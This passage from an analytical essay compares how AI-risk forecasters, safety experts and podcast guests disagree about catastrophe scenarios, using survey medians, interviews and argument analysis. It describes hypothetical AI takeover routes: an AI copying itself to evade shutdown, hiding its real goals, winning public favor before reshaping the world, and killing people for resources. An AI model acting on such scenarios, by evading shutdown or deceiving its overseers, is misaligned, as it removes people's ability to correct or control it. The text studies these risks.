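| Evidence | Can anyone usefully estimate the chance of catastrophe? | The 2025 exchange |
| Trust | Will the experts I respect change their minds? | The 2023 collaboration |
| None | Do a few small groups account for most of the impact? | Ngo and Pace's double crux, 2018 |

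Eight of the nineteen cruxes are about the scenario of catastrophe, more than under any other heading. This count is only rough, though, because merging or splitting a few rows would change it.

### The hard cases

Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about whether AI progress would be smooth or abrupt is a crux about the scenario, though it looks like one about timing. Even if they had agreed that AI would far surpass people in 2035, they would still have disagreed about whether weaker systems would have transformed the economy by then, and so about how much practice people would have had at controlling them. The crux matters less to Christiano, who thought AI would be dangerous either way.

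By the same test, whether skills transfer well is a question about timing. If Erdil had become convinced that they do, his predicted dates would have moved toward Kokotajlo's, but he would have learned nothing about how AI might harm anyone.

*AI 2027* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether an AI could gain power before most people had adopted it, by a route that avoids slow adopters such as hospitals. Such a route is part of a scenario rather than of society's response, because a response is what people do once they see the danger, and hospitals adopt AI slowly whether or not they fear it.

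One step in the story of an AI takeover is that the AI copies itself and evades shutdown, so that question is also about the scenario. It is partly about evidence too, because the skeptics gave more weight to demonstrations than to arguments.

Trust in alignment researchers is harder to separate from the scenario. If these researchers became less worried, the most likely reason would be a discovery about alignment, so a concerned forecaster who deferred to them would indirectly learn about the scenario. But most skeptics wouldn't have changed their forecasts, which suggests that the groups also disagreed about whose judgment counts as evidence.

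Christiano treated the Olympiad result as evidence about takeoff, but the contract depended only on whether AI would win gold by a certain date. Bets on the end of the world aren't in the table because they are about the conclusion itself rather than a claim it depends on.

### What each group expected by 2100

The best evidence that scenarios matter comes from a survey that a participant in the 2023 project suggested. Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the probabilities of a list of mutually exclusive outcomes by 2100. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Well-being meant the score out of ten that people give their own lives in the median country. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7. The table gives the median answers.

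| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction that neither people nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI, or people using it, cause the population to fall by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being falls below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
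| Well-being falls below 4, mainly because of AI but without people directing it | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely used | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI doesn't exist | 12% | 10% |

The gap between the two groups' forecasts varied by scenario. The concerned group's median probability was several hundred times the skeptics' for deliberate extinction by AI, about 18 times for extinction through misuse, and only half the skeptics' for misuse that makes people miserable. If the skeptics had simply been less worried about AI in general, their probabilities would have been lower for every bad outcome, by roughly the same factor. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5%, and the skeptics' to about 0.06%. Extinction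 through misuse accounts for only about 3% of that difference.

The skeptics doubted that AI would want to kill everyone. The concerned group thought extinction was 24 times as likely if AI intended it as if people did, whereas the skeptics thought it was slightly less likely if AI intended it. The skeptics also doubted that killing everyone would be possible, since they thought misuse was far more likely to make people miserable than to wipe them out.

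They had specific reasons for both doubts. Blake asked who would bother to kill every cockroach on Earth, including those that never come near a house. Flint thought an AI that wanted resources would quickly leave Earth, because nearly all resources are elsewhere in the universe. Claire pointed to Iqaluit, a Canadian city of almost 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. Ike noted that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea, about three-quarters of the population, live in rural areas at a subsistence level.

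Xander, in the concerned group, answered that he thought an expanding AI would be shortest of resources at the start, when it had only Earth's, so it would have good reason to take them from people. Riley expected that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of humanity probably wouldn't care about sparing the rest. Pascal thought an AI might first win enough public favor to reshape the world, so that few people still lived out of its reach and it knew where they were. These arguments are about a scenario in the ordinary sense, and evidence about how AI systems behave could change some of them.

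The groups also disagreed about good outcomes, which suggests that their disagreement was broader than scenarios of catastrophe. The concerned group considered a world with well-being above 8 almost three times as likely as the skeptics did. The skeptics saw about a 46% chance that powerful AI would either leave well-being in the middle range or not be widely used, while the concerned group saw a 14% chance. So the concerned group expected AI to change life more, for better as well as for worse. This difference fits the skeptics' general assumption that the world changes slowly, and doubt about one route to extinction wouldn't explain it.

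### A thousand years instead of 77

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the chance, over a longer period, of any of the six bad outcomes: the three kinds of extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and the two falls in well-being.

| When one of them first happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
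| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned group put 40% on a severe outcome within the next thousand years, and the skeptics 30%. The medians for the separate periods don't add up exactly to these totals, but they show that the concerned group placed about nine-tenths of its risk before 2100, and the skeptics about a fifth.

The groups also disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants added that such a change might not be bad.

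This is surprising, because both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the long delay, the skeptics said that many important tasks might still need people even if AI could do more than 95% of mental work, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also said that robots might take much longer to develop than AI, and that AI without robots would struggle to control physical resources. AI might also run out of useful data to learn from, or people might decide not to deploy it. James said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

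James's answer suggests a disagreement about timing, and the totals of 40% and 30% seem to support that, but they combine very different outcomes. Before 2100, extinction makes up less than 1% of the sum of the skeptics' medians for the six bad outcomes, compared with about two-thirds for the concerned group. The survey didn't ask which of these outcomes people expected after 2100. If the skeptics were thinking of surveillance states and wars, expecting those outcomes three centuries sooner wouldn't make them agree that AI will kill everyone. The totals are good evidence that both groups consider AI dangerous in the long run, but much weaker evidence that both fear the same thing. Nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, either.

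### How people in one camp read the same event

Participants within each group often had different scenarios in mind. Both groups were divided over whether explosive economic growth would raise or lower the risk, with ten participants overall saying it would raise it and eight saying it would lower it. Among the concerned participants, six thought it would lower the risk and five thought it would raise it. Among the skeptics, five thought it would raise the risk, two thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference.

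Xander, who was concerned, would have lowered his forecast to about 25%, because he thought a year of 15% growth would almost certainly mean that people had built superhuman AI and survived it for at least that year. The skeptics disagreed with each other too. Ash's forecast would have risen from 0.1% to 0.5%, while Dean's would have fallen from 1% to 0.7%. Flint saw no connection, because he thought extinction would come from a serious misalignment, with or without fast growth.

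Such growth would have alarmed Vincent and reassured Stella. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this difference to their different stories of how a catastrophe might unfold, and leave the question of how much these stories matter within each group to future research. But the difference shows that a high forecast doesn't depend on any one story. If people with opposite expectations about growth can all be very worried, something they share must explain why they are worried and the skeptics aren't.

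### Blake and Wesley look for the scenario

One recorded call shows how hard that common factor can be to find. Wesley, who was concerned about AI, wanted to know whether Blake, a skeptic, thought that AI far more capable than people would be harmless, or only that it wouldn't arrive this century. He asked Blake to imagine that aliens far more intelligent than people arrived on Earth, and that they breathed carbon dioxide and were poisoned by oxygen. If Blake thought humanity would survive, the two disagreed about how hard people are to kill, but if the aliens would terrify him, they disagreed about whether AI would be like the aliens. Blake replied that he didn't discount either scenario.

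Wesley then said that most of his own estimate came from two unsolved technical problems: supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and preventing a system from hiding its real goals. If people solved both, he thought they would be fine, and if they didn't, he put their chances at about even. Blake said that existing safeguards didn't look sufficient to him, and he didn't know whether better ones would come in time. He admitted that this might seem inconsistent with a forecast of roughly one in a thousand, and Wesley said he couldn't get that number from what Blake had described.

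The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for millions of possibilities that nobody had thought of. Wesley agreed that this was close, but asked why nearly all of those possibilities should turn out well for people. He said that if you rearranged all the atoms in the universe at random, humans wouldn't be alive in most of the arrangements. He concluded that they differed mostly over whether complexity makes survival more or less likely, and that forecasting questions couldn't resolve most of their disagreements.

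In this part of the call, Blake questioned how far to trust scenarios in general, because he thought reality would probably take some course that no scenario describes. He didn't reject any particular step in Wesley's scenario here, though he did elsewhere in the project. One conversation can't represent all 121 possible pairs, but this one brought out a point that the group medians don't show.

### Interviews and surveys of experts

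Other researchers have studied these disagreements without bringing the two sides together. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, asking which of several scenarios was most likely to be the cause of an existential catastrophe. The respondents disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their own estimates.

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organization FAR AI published in 2024, help explain why. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and what to do about it. Seven accepted the scenario of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The others may not have discussed it, so these counts don't show how the whole group divided on the question. Everyone interviewed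 took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available.

The scenarios experts feared often shaped the policies they supported. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, but the chance that a small elite would permanently hold the wealth and power AI creates at about 5%. She therefore supported releasing AI models openly so that everyone could have one. Another expert worried more about people misusing open models, and so considered them a threat to human survival.

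Alex Turner thought AI might take over, but only if someone asked it to. He pointed out that language models usually understand what a person means by a short request, whereas the older story of AI takeover assumed that AI would take requests too literally, like a genie. He would have liked AI to develop more slowly, but opposed proposals for a pause because he considered the scenarios behind them baseless.

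Others reached firm conclusions without a definite scenario. Holly Elmore wasn't much interested in which story was most likely. She assumed that AI could cause a disaster unless someone showed that it couldn't, and wanted the public to press governments for regulation. Four of the 17 leaned strongly toward thinking that events would be too complicated for any simple story. One of them, Jamie Bernardi, favored caution simply because AI could destabilize the world. Blake, by contrast, used a similar point about complexity to support a low forecast.

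*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a wider range of experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. He found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. People who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field counted correlations as low as 0.25, so the clusters show tendencies rather than two separate camps.

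His data also show which beliefs separated safety researchers from academics. In the table, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 |
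| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 |

The two groups were fairly close on whether AI will have goals and a drive to preserve itself. They disagreed much more about whether people could stop it and how soon it would arrive, which are matters of scenario and timing. Only about ten of those surveyed were safety researchers. The response rate was 10%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

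Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the concepts partly explains the disagreement. In his sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and the least familiar people were the least concerned. But people may learn the vocabulary because they are already worried. The skeptics in the 2023 project discussed instrumental convergence at length and remained skeptics, so learning the concept isn't always enough to make people worry.

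### Podcast guests who never argued with each other

*Why They Disagree* analyzes a much larger body of argument. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which ran from 2018 to March 2026. The models also filled in steps that speakers had left unstated. Two models worked separately on each task, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision.

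They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. On average, about 40% of the roots were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present or past facts, 11% about values and 4% about definitions. Facts made up 39% of the speakers' premises but only 19% of the roots, so speakers mentioned many facts that their opponents could accept.

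One pair was Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argued that everyone would have an AI assistant that blocked manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug. The analysis found three root disagreements: whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster with no second chance. Four other disagreements depended on the first of these.

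*Why They Disagree* sums up the existential risk debate as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, so its makers can leave out the drives for dominance and survival that evolution gave to animals. Pessimists think abilities and goals can emerge that nobody planned or foresaw. This is a disagreement about the scenario of catastrophe. But the optimists' most common argument, which ten speakers made, was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, which is mainly a claim about timing.

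The large share of causal disagreements is weaker evidence that scenarios are the main issue than it seems, because the method made this result more likely. It sorted every premise into five types, none of which covered trust or standards of evidence. If a guest thought long theoretical arguments were worthless, the models would have had to record this as some other kind of claim. Two speakers objected that extinction scenarios rely on overly simple models of AI, and the analysis lists this as a causal argument about how fast AI will develop. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is good evidence that the models summarized speakers accurately but weaker evidence that they classified the disagreements correctly.

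### How far scenarios explain disputes about strategy

Among people who already take existential risk seriously, much of the disagreement about what to do comes from expecting different scenarios. Belrose and the expert who feared misuse disagreed about open models because they feared different disasters. Yudkowsky wanted a pivotal act because he expected no safe period in which AI could help with alignment, while Ngo thought there might be one. If any of them came to expect a different scenario, they would probably change their strategy too.

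Scenarios explain less of the dispute between these people and the skeptics. Nearly all of the difference in the 2023 extinction forecasts came from AI acting without human direction, so the two sides clearly disagreed about that scenario. But many skeptics doubted it partly for reasons that a better argument for one of its steps would not address: they distrusted long arguments, expected the world to change slowly and assumed people would deal with danger as it appeared.

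People also don't need to share a scenario to support the same policy. Elmore wanted regulation without settling on any scenario of how AI would cause a disaster. Ben Cottier, another of the experts FAR AI interviewed, wanted to buy time because he doubted that researchers could quickly find a good way to align AI.
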